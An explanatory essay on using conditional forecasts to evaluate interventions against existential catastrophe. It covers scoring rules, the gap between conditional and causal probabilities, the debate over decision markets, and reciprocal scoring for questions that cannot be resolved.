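# Conditional forecasts of catastrophe as a way to evaluate interventions

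## What it means to forecast a catastrophe with and without an intervention

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills all of humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Researchers discuss causes such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Governments and foundations that fund prevention have to choose between treaties, research programmes and regulations without seeing which of them worked. Conditional forecasting can inform this choice. A researcher asks people how likely the catastrophe is, then how likely it is given that a policy is in force or some event has happened, and treats the difference between the two answers as evidence about the policy or event.

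Researchers rely on forecasters' opinions about extinction because they cannot measure an intervention's effect on it directly. A health ministry can learn whether a vaccine works by counting infections among people who took it and people who did not. Nobody can do the same for extinction. Humanity has never gone extinct, and with only one world, nobody can try a policy in some worlds and withhold it from others. If an extinction did happen, no one would be left to record it. People who write forecasting questions have to allow for this last problem. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked participants whether world output in some year up to 2070 would exceed its previous peak by 15%. The rules for settling that question cover human extinction by assuming one human of working age who produces one good of minimal value.

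Near misses and smaller disasters supply some data, but forecasters still have to judge how much a false alarm at a missile base, for example, should change their estimate of the odds of extinction.

### Belief, baseline and relative risk

A 20% chance that AI causes human extinction before 2100 expresses a degree of belief. It can't be a frequency over many trials, like the one-in-six chance that a fair die shows a four, because this century happens only once. Someone who holds this belief should be as willing to bet on extinction as to bet, for the same prize, on drawing a red ball from an urn in which 20 of the 100 balls are red, ignoring the fact that nobody could collect the prize after extinction.

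*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues against using a single number for a person's probability of AI catastrophe, known in slang as "pdoom". It argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes more from ignorance than from chance, so a pair of numbers for belief and plausibility describes it better. The paper's example is a die that has a star on one face and may have stars on three others. The belief that a roll will show a star is 1/6, the share of faces known to have one, and the plausibility is 4/6, the share that could have one. The objection is a strong one, but an interval that wide would be larger than most of the effects attributed to policies, and studies that compare policies mostly use single numbers.

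Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% with no further assumption, and at 15% if the major powers sign a certain treaty. The first number is her baseline and the second is her conditional forecast. Dividing the second by the first gives a relative risk of 0.75, so by her estimates the risk falls by a quarter. This ratio makes it possible to compare forecasters whose baselines are far apart. If one forecaster has a baseline of 25% and another has a baseline of 0.1%, and both give the treaty a relative risk of 0.75, they agree on the proportional reduction, but the first expects the treaty to remove 6.25 percentage points of risk and the second expects it to remove 0.025.

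### Resolution and the Brier score

Resolving a question means settling it as true or false by criteria written beforehand. "Will AI become dangerous?" cannot be resolved because it has no such criteria. Rosenberg and colleagues instead asked whether, by the end of 2030, METR (an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar project would conclude that leading models can work out how to replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. This is an indicator question, a nearer-term question whose answer should change the forecast of a distant outcome. Their ultimate question, about the distant outcome itself, was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It also has written criteria, but one way to meet them is for annual world output to stay below $1 trillion for at least a million years, which is too long for anyone to check in practice.

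The Brier score measures the accuracy of a forecast once the question has resolved. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Some authors double the score. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), a plan for forecasting tournaments on such risks, uses a scale from 0 to 2 on which a 50% forecast scores 0.5, so comparing scores across studies requires knowing which version each one reports.

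Under the Brier score, someone who believes *q* but reports *p* can expect to do worse by (*p* − *q*)² than if they had reported *q*. Honesty is therefore the best strategy, and any rule for which this is true is called a proper scoring rule. But the Brier score gives forecasters little incentive to be careful with very small probabilities, such as those of catastrophes. A forecaster who believes 0.1% and reports 1%, a tenfold exaggeration, can expect to do worse by only 0.000081. For this reason Karger and colleagues prefer a logarithmic rule, under which the score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If the unlikely event occurs, forecasts of 0.1% and 1% score −6.9 and −4.6 under this rule, compared with 0.998 and 0.980 under the Brier score, and a forecast of zero scores minus infinity.

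### What a coherent forecaster can say

Write U for the ultimate question, C for the condition, and P(U|C) for the probability of U given C. Since C either happens or does not,

P(U) = P(U|C) × P(C) + P(U|not C) × (1 − P(C)).

The baseline is an average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely each case is. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried forecaster with a baseline of 25%, who sees a 20% chance of some encouraging development by 2030. She puts the risk at 6.2% if it happens and 29.7% if it does not, which gives the baseline (20% × 6.2% + 80% × 29.7% = 25%). Rosenberg and colleagues chose these illustrative figures to show how much a typical worried participant expected to learn from the most informative question they were asked. In the matching example, a sceptic with a baseline of 1% sees a 20% chance of an alarming development, and puts the risk at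 3.37% if it happens and 0.41% if it does not.

The baseline must therefore lie between the two conditional forecasts. If a treaty would lower a forecaster's estimate of the risk, its absence must raise it, and the two changes must cancel when weighted by their probabilities. In the first example, good news has a probability of one in five and would lower the risk by 18.8 points, while bad news has a probability of four in five and would raise it by 4.7 points. A low baseline also limits the chance of a large increase. A sceptic at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ending up above 1%, because a larger chance would by itself put the baseline above 0.1%. Rosenberg's group offer this as one reason why their near-term questions did so little to close the gap between sceptics and worried forecasters.

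The identity can also reveal incoherent answers. The study asked for the baseline, the probability of the condition and P(U|C), and computed P(U|not C) from those three. Someone who gives a condition a 10% chance, and catastrophe a 50% chance if the condition holds, must give a baseline of at least 5% to be coherent. If they give 1%, the computed P(U|not C) is negative. The researchers asked for revisions in such cases and dropped the six of 647 sets of answers that stayed incoherent. They also dropped seven sets in which the computed probability was exactly 0% or 100%.

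A loss of 2% is less reassuring than it looks, because many worried forecasters could not have failed the check. A forecaster who puts the baseline at 25% and the probability of the condition at 20% passes with any P(U|C) from 0% to 100%. With a baseline of 0.1% and a condition at 5%, any P(U|C) above 2% fails. Computing the risk without the condition from the other three numbers also magnifies errors in them. The median worried participant thought it 80% likely that the government would require tests of AI models before deployment, and at that level an error of one percentage point in the baseline changes the computed risk without the requirement by five points.

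Inconsistent forecasts can still be useful. In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, Molly (2025), who works at the forecasting platform Metaculus, imagines an expert who first puts a risk at 10%. The expert then estimates the risk with and without a related event, and these answers imply a baseline of 13%. Molly takes the discrepancy as a sign that the event matters, because considering it changed the expert's mind. That makes sense for someone who wants to draw out what an expert knows. The discrepancy is more of a problem for someone evaluating a policy, because a three-point shift that comes only from thinking harder could be as large as the effect they hoped to measure.

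Relative risk measured against the baseline understates the effect of a policy that is likely to be adopted, because the baseline already includes the chance of adoption. If a policy is 80% likely to pass, and the risk of catastrophe is 10% if it passes and 30% if it does not, the baseline risk is 14%. The relative risk against that baseline is 10/14, or about 0.71, while the relative risk against the world without the policy is 10/30, or about 0.33.

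### Warning signs, policy effects and rankings

Researchers put these numbers to different uses, and the uses make different demands.

Some people use conditional forecasts to find warning signs. Among the worried participants in *Roots of Disagreement*, the median forecast of the risk of an AI catastrophe was 40% if major powers formally went to war with each other by 2030, and about 19% if they did not. For someone watching for danger, it hardly matters whether the war would cause the catastrophe or only accompany its cause, because either way the war would be a sign of higher risk.

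Estimating a policy's effect is harder, because the forecast has to isolate what the policy itself does. Karger and colleagues propose asking how the probabilities would change if a government implemented the policy immediately and all else stayed constant, then subtracting the risk with the policy from the risk without it. Surveys on nuclear and biological risk have used a similar approach with lists of candidate policies.

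A funder who needs to rank policies has to consider the size of each risk and the cost of reducing it. Halving a threat of 1 in 1,000 does a hundred times as much good as halving a threat of 1 in 100,000, although the relative risk is 0.5 in both cases. Cost can change the ranking again. In an example from the same plan, one policy reduces risk by 1% for $1 million, another by 2% for $100 million and a third by 5% for $1 billion. The first reduces risk the most per dollar, but a funder who has $100 million and can choose only one should take the second. If forecasters overstate every risk by the same factor, the ranking stays the same. Errors that differ from policy to policy can change it, and a small error is enough to swap two policies that are close together.

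### Whom researchers ask

Most studies use subject experts, superforecasters (generalists who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments), or both. Experts understand mechanisms such as how a pathogen spreads or how engineers train an AI model. Superforecasters know less about these mechanisms but are practised at turning what they know into probabilities. Molly compares this to agriculture, where farmers understand crops far better than traders do but do not seem to be better at trading crop futures. Before results were available from any forecasting tournament on existential risk, Karger and colleagues expected superforecasters to predict more accurately. They suspected that specialists would be better at devising warning signs but also quicker to predict events that fit their own theories.

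The choice of forecasters can affect the results more than any other part of the design. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people worried about AI, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The median sceptic initially put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%. Because the organisers picked people who disagreed, this 250-fold gap does not measure how much superforecasters and AI safety researchers differ in general. We also can't use forecasting records to tell which group is right, because the evidence that some people forecast well comes mostly from geopolitical questions with horizons of up to two years. In one large competition, the average question stayed open for 214 days.

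Even careful forecasts from well-chosen people leave three difficulties that any evidence for the method has to address. The first is that the difference between the two forecasts may not be the effect of the intervention. A forecaster who hears that governments have passed strict AI laws by 2030 may infer that something frightening prompted them, and so raise their estimate of the risk even though they think the laws help.

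The forecasts may also never be scored. An estimate for 2100 can't be checked in time to be useful, and a forecast of what would happen if a government adopted a policy can never be checked if the government rejects it. One attempt to get around this is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting the median answer of another skilled group.

The differences may also be noise. Rosenberg and colleagues resampled their small groups at random, with replacement, to test how much their ranking of indicator questions depended on which eleven people took part. Much of the sceptics' ranking did not hold up, and a question about AI regulation came out ahead of the next-ranked question in only about half of the new samples.

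## Why two conditional forecasts may not show what a policy does

To estimate whether a mask mandate would save lives in a pandemic, a government adviser could ask forecasters how many Americans will die if the government requires masks for at least three months and how many will die if it does not, then subtract one answer from the other. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, warned against reading the difference as the effect of the mandate. Masks may reduce deaths, but a high death toll also makes a mandate more likely. A forecaster who is convinced that masks work may still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, because she expects a mandate mainly if the pandemic is severe. Both of her forecasts could be accurate, but the difference between them would suggest that the mandate increases deaths.

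The confusion arises because "if there is a mandate" can mean either "in the futures where a mandate happens" or "if we impose one". *Conditional prediction markets are evidential not causal*, a 2024 post by the blogger philh, draws this distinction for betting markets. A conditional probability, P(U|C), has the first meaning. Statisticians write the second as P(U|do(C)), the probability of U if somebody makes C happen, regardless of what would normally have led to C. A policymaker needs this second, causal probability.

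*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, illustrates the gap with vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself might reduce the risk a little. Economists call this problem endogeneity and usually encounter it in data about the past. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* (2021), the blogger Scott Alexander described the mask example as the same problem applied to the future.

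### A worked example with two worlds

Consider a forecaster who does not know which of two worlds she lives in. In the alarming world, which she thinks 30% likely, the risk of catastrophe is 20% without a certain policy, and the government sees the danger and adopts the policy 80% of the time. In the calm world, which she thinks 70% likely, the risk without the policy is 2%, and the government adopts it only 10% of the time. She believes that the policy cuts the risk by a quarter in either world. That leaves four possible cases:

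| World | Does the government adopt the policy? | Probability of this case | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | Yes | 24% | 15% |
| Alarming | No | 6% | 20% |
| Calm | Yes | 7% | 1.5% |
| Calm | No | 63% | 2% |

She finds the conditional forecast with the policy by averaging the two "yes" rows, weighted by their probabilities: (24% × 15% + 7% × 1.5%) / 31%, or about 12.0%. The same calculation for the two "no" rows gives (6% × 20% + 63% × 2%) / 69%, or about 3.6%. A reader who compared these figures would think the policy more than triples the risk.

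To find the policy's causal effect, she keeps the probabilities of the two worlds at their original 30% and 70%, since imposing a policy does not change which world she is in. With the policy, the risk is 30% × 15% + 70% × 1.5%, or about 5.6%. Without it, the risk is 30% × 20% + 70% × 2%, or 7.4%. The ratio is 0.75, the same as within each world.

The conditional forecasts do not isolate the policy's effect, because adoption is evidence about the world. If the forecaster learns that the government has adopted the policy, she should raise her probability of the alarming world from 30% to 77%, and if she learns that it has not, she should lower it to 9%. This difference outweighs the policy's modest benefit, so her forecast of catastrophe is higher with adoption (12.0%) than without it (3.6%). Checking only for coherence would not reveal the problem, because the two forecasts, weighted by the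 31% and 69% chances of adoption and no adoption, average to her baseline of 6.2%.

The bias can also make a policy look better than it is. For example, a treaty might have no effect in either of two equally likely worlds. In one, governments are careful, the risk is 2%, and they sign the treaty 80% of the time. In the other, governments are reckless, the risk is 10%, and they sign 20% of the time. The conditional forecasts are 3.6% with the treaty and 8.4% without it, so the treaty seems to cut the risk by more than half. For many policies on AI or nuclear weapons, the bias could plausibly go either way. Governments might pass strict laws because they are frightened or because they are competent, so a researcher cannot correct every estimate in the same direction.

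### Assuming immediate adoption

To avoid this problem, Karger's group recommend wording policy questions so that the policy takes effect immediately and all else stays equal. Forecasters can then concentrate on what masks do to the spread of a virus, without having to consider what political circumstances would produce a mask mandate. Karger and colleagues used this approach in a tournament on COVID-19 policies.

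The immediate start matters. If researchers had asked in March 2020 about a mandate starting in March 2021, forecasters would have had to imagine every state the pandemic might be in a year later, estimate the effect of masks in each, and average the results. Questions about catastrophe often pose the same difficulty, since they may concern a law that could pass at any time in the next several years.

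Because the baseline includes some chance of adoption, comparing against it still understates the policy's effect. In the two-world example, the baseline is 6.2% and the risk with immediate adoption is 5.6%, which gives a relative risk of 0.90 instead of 0.75. The government was already likely to adopt the policy in the alarming world, where it does the most good, so adopting it in both worlds adds little. This is the right comparison for a campaigner who wants to know what she would gain by getting the policy adopted now, but finding out whether the policy works requires the risk without it. Karger and colleagues mention a version with a third question, on the probability of catastrophe if the government does not implement the policy immediately. That condition still allows adoption next year, so the question would have to rule out adoption for the whole period to recover the 7.4% in the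 example.

The approach also relies on forecasters to follow an instruction that conflicts with their habits. Good forecasters draw inferences from everything they hear, but here they must assume that a government has acted and infer nothing from it. In the example, a small lapse is enough to spoil the estimate. If the news of adoption raises the forecaster's probability of the alarming world from 30% to 35%, her forecast with the policy rises to about 6.2%, and the whole benefit relative to the baseline vanishes. A researcher could test for this by asking forecasters how dangerous they think the world is, with and without the assumed policy, and checking that the two answers match.

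Forecasters can imagine "all else equal" more easily for some policies than for others. A president could order a mask mandate tomorrow without much else having changed. But a treaty tomorrow between the United States and China to limit AI development would require both governments to have already changed their minds about AI, so a forecaster who tries to hold everything else fixed has to decide which of those changes to count as part of the treaty. Two forecasters who decide differently may give very different answers even if they agree about what the treaty's terms would accomplish. The question writer can reduce this ambiguity by describing how the policy comes about.

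### Conditioning on the state of the world

Another repair is to leave adoption to the ordinary political process and ask for separate forecasts for each state of the world. In the two-world example, the forecaster would put the risk of catastrophe in the alarming world at 15% with the policy and 20% without it, and in the calm world at 1.5% and 2%. The comparison within each world is fair, and averaging the forecasts with weights of 30% for the alarming world and 70% for the calm one gives the exact causal figures.

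Forecasting separately for alarming and calm worlds works because the two worlds capture everything that affects both the risk and the government's choice. In practice, the question writer needs an observable stand-in for "alarming". Suppose she picks a serious AI accident, which has happened by the time of the decision in 80% of alarming worlds and 20% of calm ones, while the government still responds to the true danger. Forecasting separately for worlds with and without an accident, then averaging, gives about 10.1% with the policy and 4.1% without it. That is better than 12.0% and 3.6%, but the stand-in removes little of the bias, and the policy still appears to more than double the risk.

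Dynomight (2022), in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, considers the same fix for a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. Four betting markets would forecast the share price, one for each combination of dismissal or no dismissal and recession or no recession. Dynomight dislikes the idea because it has the same problems as any study that controls for variables. The method has to control for everything that influences both the decision and the outcome, and must not control for anything the decision influences. Controlling for an accident that occurs after the government acts can break the second rule. If the policy works by preventing accidents, comparing only the worlds that had one leaves out part of its benefit.

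Timing solves part of the problem. If a question asks about a dismissal next month and a share price two years later, a fall in that price cannot have caused the dismissal. In forecasts of catastrophe by 2100, the policy usually comes first too. An extinction in 2080 cannot cause a law in 2028, but the danger that leads to it may already exist in 2028 and be the reason for the law.

Even a well-informed forecaster has difficulty separating a decision's effects from what it reveals about the people who make it. In 2022, traders on a market that used internet points put the probability of a nuclear launch in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and their other prices implied 5.4% if it did not. Clashes between NATO and Russian aircraft could explain the difference, and Dynomight thought they probably did. But a declaration would also reveal that NATO's leaders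 were more aggressive than people had thought, and more likely to take other risks. To control for the leaders' temperament, a question writer would need a way to observe it before the decision.

### Letting chance decide

If a coin toss determines whether the government adopts the policy, learning that it has done so gives the forecaster no information about the state of the world. Her probability of the alarming world stays at 30%, and her conditional forecasts become the causal ones, 5.6% and 7.4%. Nobody would want to make every decision this way, so proposals use randomness sparingly. In Dynomight's version, the organiser of a betting market rolls a 20-sided die. On any number from 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the organiser decides however they like. On a 20, the bets stand and a coin toss settles the decision. Bettors can make money only when the coin decides, so they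 have reason to forecast the causal effect, and the organiser can use their forecasts the other 95% of the time.

The economist Robin Hanson prefers to randomise in only one direction. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he suggests rejecting at random about 5% of the proposals that the decision-maker would otherwise accept, since failing to make a change usually does less harm than making an unwanted one. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without the proposals. A reader replied that the forecast would have to be conditional on the rejection being random, and the two-world example shows why. With random rejections mixed in among the ordinary ones, the forecast without the policy rises only from 3.6% to 3.8%, because most rejections still happen in the calm world. A forecast conditional on random rejection is 15.9%, and comparing this with the 12.0% for adopted policies gives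 the correct relative risk of 0.75. This estimates the policy's effect in places where the government wanted to adopt it.

Sometimes randomization happens without anyone arranging it. Hanson has suggested betting on an election's effects only if the vote is nearly tied, so that the winner is close to random. Dynomight likes the idea but points out that a near-tie can have effects of its own. For example, a candidate who disputes narrow defeats might cause riots after a close result but do no harm after a clear one.

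For interventions against catastrophe, randomisation is more useful as a thought experiment than in practice. A foundation could choose research proposals by lottery and see what they achieve within a few years, but governments are unlikely to decide on a no-fly zone or an AI treaty at random. A survey can still ask forecasters to imagine that a lottery picked the policy. Unlike the phrase "all else equal", this gives them a concrete reason to infer nothing from the policy's adoption.

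### The dispute over decision markets

These arguments matter most to people who want conditional forecasts to determine decisions. In *My Best Idea*, Hanson (2026) dates his proposal for decision markets to April 1996. In such a market, traders bet on whether an outcome will happen if somebody makes a particular decision. A trader might pay 12 cents for a contract that returns $1 if the outcome happens and nothing if it does not. If nobody makes the decision, the market cancels the bet and returns the 12 cents. The price traders settle on serves as a conditional forecast of the outcome, and a second market does the same for the alternative decision. Hanson calls this futarchy when it governs a country or an organisation, with people voting on what they value and traders determining which policy would best provide it.

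Writers on prediction markets have objected for years that such prices are the wrong kind of probability for judging what a policy does. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, is an early general statement of this objection. It gives the example of a market on whether a nuclear weapon will hit the United States, conditional on who wins the presidency. Whether Kim Jong Un still leads North Korea affects both the election and the chance of an attack, so the prices differ between candidates for reasons unrelated to what either would do in office.

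In his slides for a talk titled *Conditional Markets*, Hanson calls this problem decision selection bias. It arises when traders expect the decision-maker to use information that the traders lack. He relates it to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to treat one's own choice as evidence of something the choice cannot change. In an example from *Decision Selection Bias*, a company's board knows exactly what the shares would be worth with and without the current chief executive, while traders know only a range of possibilities. The board dismisses him only if that is better for the shares, so traders betting on the price after a dismissal should average over only the cases where dismissal is better. Hanson chose the range so that dismissal was better on average, but the share price conditional on keeping him was higher than the price conditional on dismissing him. He describes this as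 a worst case, and also tried ranges in which the conditional prices favoured the right choice.

In his view, the two kinds of probability differ only when the decision uses information that the prices don't reflect. So he would announce the time of the decision in advance, let insiders trade, and read the prices just before the decision. This can remove the bias in the two-world example. If traders know at the moment of decision that the world is alarming, they put the risk at 15% with the policy and 20% without it.

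Dynomight argues that letting the market choose the policy would not solve the problem, even though the government would then have no private reasons for the choice. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Traders bet on heads for each coin, and the organisers toss the coin with the higher price and refund bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but if traders expect somebody to find out which kind coin B is before the market closes, a contract on B is worth nearly $1. If B always lands heads, its price rises and the contract pays. If it always lands tails, its price collapses and the trader gets a refund. Dynomight also proves that no payout scheme can fix this as long as the market refunds every bet on a rejected option. The payouts then never depend on what a rejected option would have done,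 so traders have no reason to reveal what they believe about it.

When a user of the play-money site Manifold ran this market, traders drove the price of coin B far above that of coin A. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a 2025 piece from the site's newsletter, treats the result as an artificial edge case and compares it to gerrymandering, a flaw that careful design can limit. The result required precisely known odds, a secret that came out before the market closed, and a decision based on the market's own prices. The second condition is common in real policy, because accidents, leaks and intelligence reports often bring new information after people have made their forecasts and before a government acts.

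Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that the prices in the coin market are biased, and attributes the bias to traders setting a price before information arrives and somebody decides. Dynomight had noted that prices in the original market were correct by the time it closed, and devised a harder version. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes immediately and a 1 in 30 chance that the organisers reveal the nature of coin B. In this version, the price is still biased just before the decision.

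The distortion in this version can be large enough to make the market choose a clearly worse option. If traders care only about expected profit, coin B with a probability *q* of being the always-heads kind should trade at 2*q*/(1 + *q*) until the secret comes out, as long as this is above coin A's price. When *q* is 59%, the price is about 74 cents. With only a 45% chance of heads, coin B would still trade at about 62 cents, so the market would choose it over coin A, at 60 cents, if trading closed before the secret came out.

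Hanson proposes holding a new market just before every possible decision time, with coin A, coin B and waiting as the options, so that information arriving later cannot affect whether today's bets stand. This deals with both coin markets, and it is a reasonable design for a company that can schedule its decisions. One of Dynomight's remedies is for a market whose organiser acts only on proposals priced above a threshold. Below the threshold, the organiser goes ahead one time in ten anyway, with the stakes multiplied by ten. The theorem on payouts does not rule this out, because the organiser sometimes acts on a rejected option. The decision-maker has to accept limits on timing under Hanson's remedy and on discretion under Dynomight's.

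Hanson is right that a well-run market can avoid much of the bias, and Dynomight is right that conditional forecasts do not remove it automatically. Forecasts of catastrophe usually do not meet Hanson's conditions. A survey that asks about the risk of extinction if governments license AI developers by 2030 collects its answers years before any government decides, and officials will learn a great deal in the meantime. Hanson warns against this order, in which new information arrives after the price is set and before the decision. His slides describe the problem as uncommon. That may be true of dismissing chief executives, but governments often adopt emergency policies because of the danger being forecast.

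### Reading a conditional forecast as a warning sign

As with the forecasts about war between major powers, someone who is only watching for danger does not need a causal estimate. In the two-world example, suppose a hospital or a foreign government cannot see what the policymakers see and has no say in their decision. When the policy is adopted, it should raise its estimate of the risk from 6.2% to 12.0%, and it might reasonably stockpile supplies or draw up evacuation plans. The 12.0% is the correct risk for that observer and already includes the policy's benefit. Using the causal figure of 5.6% would leave the observer badly underprepared.

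The policymakers themselves should not read the forecast this way. They already know why they are acting, and they cannot make the world safer by rejecting a policy just because adopting it would worry observers. Dynomight, who wants more conditional markets, recommends treating their prices like observational statistics, as one piece of information to use sceptically.

A policy's adoption also stops being a warning sign if the reasons for adopting it change. Suppose an election brings in a government that would adopt the policy 80% of the time in either world, because the policy is popular. Its adoption would then provide no evidence about the danger, and the conditional forecast would fall from 12.0% to 5.6%, even though neither the policy nor the risk in each world had changed. So a forecaster who names a law as a warning sign should also say which government she expects to pass it, and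 why.

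## How to score forecasts that will never be checked

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy only if somebody eventually compares the forecast with what happened. There are four obstacles to making that comparison for forecasts of catastrophe. With the wording that best isolates a policy's effect, forecasters suppose that a government adopts the policy immediately with all else equal. This adds to the difficulty, because that will never happen and so no event can settle the question.

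### Why ordinary scoring fails

The most obvious obstacle is delay. Someone who forecasts extinction by 2100 will probably not live to collect a prize in 2101, and she gets no feedback in the meantime. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger et al.) cites an earlier study in which Tetlock tracked political experts' predictions. Accuracy fell fastest when experts attached to one big theory made five-year forecasts in their own fields. Tetlock thought the distant deadline let them follow the theory instead of the evidence.

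Extinction also leaves nobody to pay or to be paid. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) compares this to asking an employee how likely her firm is to go bankrupt next quarter, and paying her for accuracy after the quarter ends. If the firm fails, she gets nothing whatever she said. Only the cases in which it survives affect her pay, and in those the best answer is zero. If a forecaster believes that extinction has a 20% chance, her expected penalty under the Brier score is 80% of the square of her answer, which is smallest when she says zero. The logarithmic rule has the same flaw. A lesser catastrophe weakens the incentive to answer truthfully but doesn't remove it. If she gives such a catastrophe a 20% chance, and money would be worth a tenth as much to her afterwards, her best answer under the Brier score is about 2.4%.

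A conditional forecast goes unscored whenever its condition fails. If a government has a 10% chance of adopting a policy, a forecast of what would happen under that policy has a 90% chance of never being scored. This does not reward lying. As Lehmann notes, a proper rule stays proper when there is a fixed chance that it will be applied, whereas with extinction that chance depends on the outcome being forecast. A condition that may fail only weakens the incentive to be accurate. In this example, a forecaster who shades her answer by ten percentage points expects to lose 0.001 on the Brier score instead of 0.01. An organiser could make up for this by offering ten times the prize, but would still learn nothing about the accuracy of forecasts for policies that governments reject. Even when a government adopts a policy, nobody can check the forecast of what would have happened without it, so nobody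 can check the policy's predicted effect.

Errors in small probabilities barely affect the Brier score. Reporting 1% when the truth is 0.1% adds only 0.000081 to the expected penalty, while reporting 59% when the truth is 50%, an error ten times as large, adds a hundred times as much. Under the logarithmic score, the first error adds 0.0067 and the second 0.0165, so the penalty for exaggerating the chance of catastrophe is about two-fifths of the penalty for the error near the middle. The logarithmic score also penalizes underestimating a small risk more than overestimating it. Reporting 0.1% when the truth is 1% adds 0.0141, about twice the penalty for the opposite mistake, while the Brier score penalizes the two equally.

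The choice of rule can therefore decide who looks like a good forecaster. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers studied forecasts of world events and found that conclusions varied greatly between proper rules. But no rule gives much information about forecasts of events that almost never happen. If 100 unrelated events each have a true probability of 0.1%, there is about a 90% chance that none of them occurs. A forecaster who said zero every time would then have a perfect score under either rule.

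Some people would penalise underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates, since underestimates could lead to more deaths. Karger and colleagues oppose this. They would ask forecasters for their honest beliefs and let policymakers decide how much worse one mistake is than the other. They say that if policymakers ignore any risk below 1%, researchers should educate the policymakers rather than change the forecasts.

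### Paying forecasters to predict other forecasters

An organiser who cannot observe the outcome can still compare forecasters with one another. The simplest method is to reward people for giving the same answer. In a computer game that von Ahn and Dabbish designed in 2004, for example, two players saw an image and earned points if their labels matched. Lehmann illustrates the method's weakness with a picture of an Iberian lynx. A player who recognises the species but doubts that her partner will has reason to type only "lynx", because she is rewarded for what she expects others to know. The organiser then never learns that she recognised the species.

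Reciprocal scoring is meant to improve on this by choosing the other forecasters carefully. Karger and colleagues recruit people with strong records, divide them into two teams that cannot communicate, and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. The prize falls with the squared distance from that median. If the median is 4%, a prediction of 6% is off by two points and a prediction of 14% is off by ten, so the second error counts 25 times as much. Organisers can pay everyone as soon as both teams have answered. In Karger and colleagues' randomised experiment, the method was about as accurate as Brier scoring on the main measure.

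This deals with delay, extinction and void conditions, because the payment no longer depends on the event. It handles small probabilities no better than the Brier score does, because squared distance makes the gap between 0.1% and 1% negligible. An organiser who cares about such differences would have to compare the logarithms of the forecasts or use another rule that is sensitive near zero.

### The three-player game

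Whether reciprocal scoring produces honest answers depends on what forecasters expect from one another. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three players, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They cannot confer, and each wins a large prize only if all three answers match.

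In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. If all three players answer 500 million, anyone who switches loses the prize, so this is an equilibrium. Everyone answering 100 million is also an equilibrium, and so is everyone answering zero. The organiser can't disqualify the lazy answers, because she is running the contest to find the best estimate and doesn't already know that it is 500 million.

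To remove the lazy equilibria, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always does the work. Bob and Charlie know that at least one player always does the work, but not necessarily which one, and they believe that everyone who does it will arrive at the same number. Bob and Charlie can now win only by matching Anna, which means doing the modelling themselves. As long as the prize is worth the effort, the only equilibrium left is for everyone to answer 500 million. This holds even with a million players.

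The result relies on the rule that all the answers must match. For real tournaments, Karger and colleagues replace that rule with the prize based on the other team's median, which they expect to elicit more effort. But under the median rule, one player like Anna is not enough. If all her teammates answer zero, her team's median is zero, and the other team's members do best by answering zero as well. To rule this out, the players must know that most members of at least one team will do the work. The other team then has to match a careful median, and any lazy members of the first team have to match the other team's careful reply. It is reasonable to expect most members of a team of superforecasters to do the work, but much less reasonable to expect it of people recruited at random from a survey website.

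### The signal model

Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical model in which forecasters care about the truth for its own sake. Call the true answer θ. Each forecaster chooses an effort *e*, at a cost C(*e*), and receives a signal, which is θ plus a random error with variance 1/*e*. More effort therefore gives her a more accurate signal. She then reports a forecast *f*, and her payoff is

−*a*(*f* − θ)² − *p*(*f* − F)² − C(*e*),

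where F is the average of all the forecasts, *a* measures how much she cares about being right, and *p* is the size of the organiser's prize. The model uses the average for simplicity, while the tournaments use the median so that a few extreme answers don't distort the target.

She knows neither θ nor F when she reports, so she relies on what she expects them to be, given her signal. To find her best forecast, set the derivative of her expected payoff with respect to *f* to zero:

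*a*(*f* − E[θ]) + *p*(*f* − E[F]) = 0, so *f* = (*a* E[θ] + *p* E[F]) / (*a* + *p*).

Her best forecast is a weighted average of what she thinks is true and what she thinks the others will say. These generally differ, but the model makes them equal by assuming a flat prior, meaning that every value of θ seemed equally plausible before anyone did any research. Her best estimate of θ is then her own signal. If the others report their signals honestly, their errors cancel in a large crowd and F equals θ, so her best estimate of F is also her own signal. She therefore reports her signal, and so does everyone else.

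A larger prize also makes effort more worthwhile for her, because her expected loss from inaccuracy is (*a* + *p*)/*e* when everyone is honest. The prize is the only way an organiser who cannot observe θ can reward accuracy.

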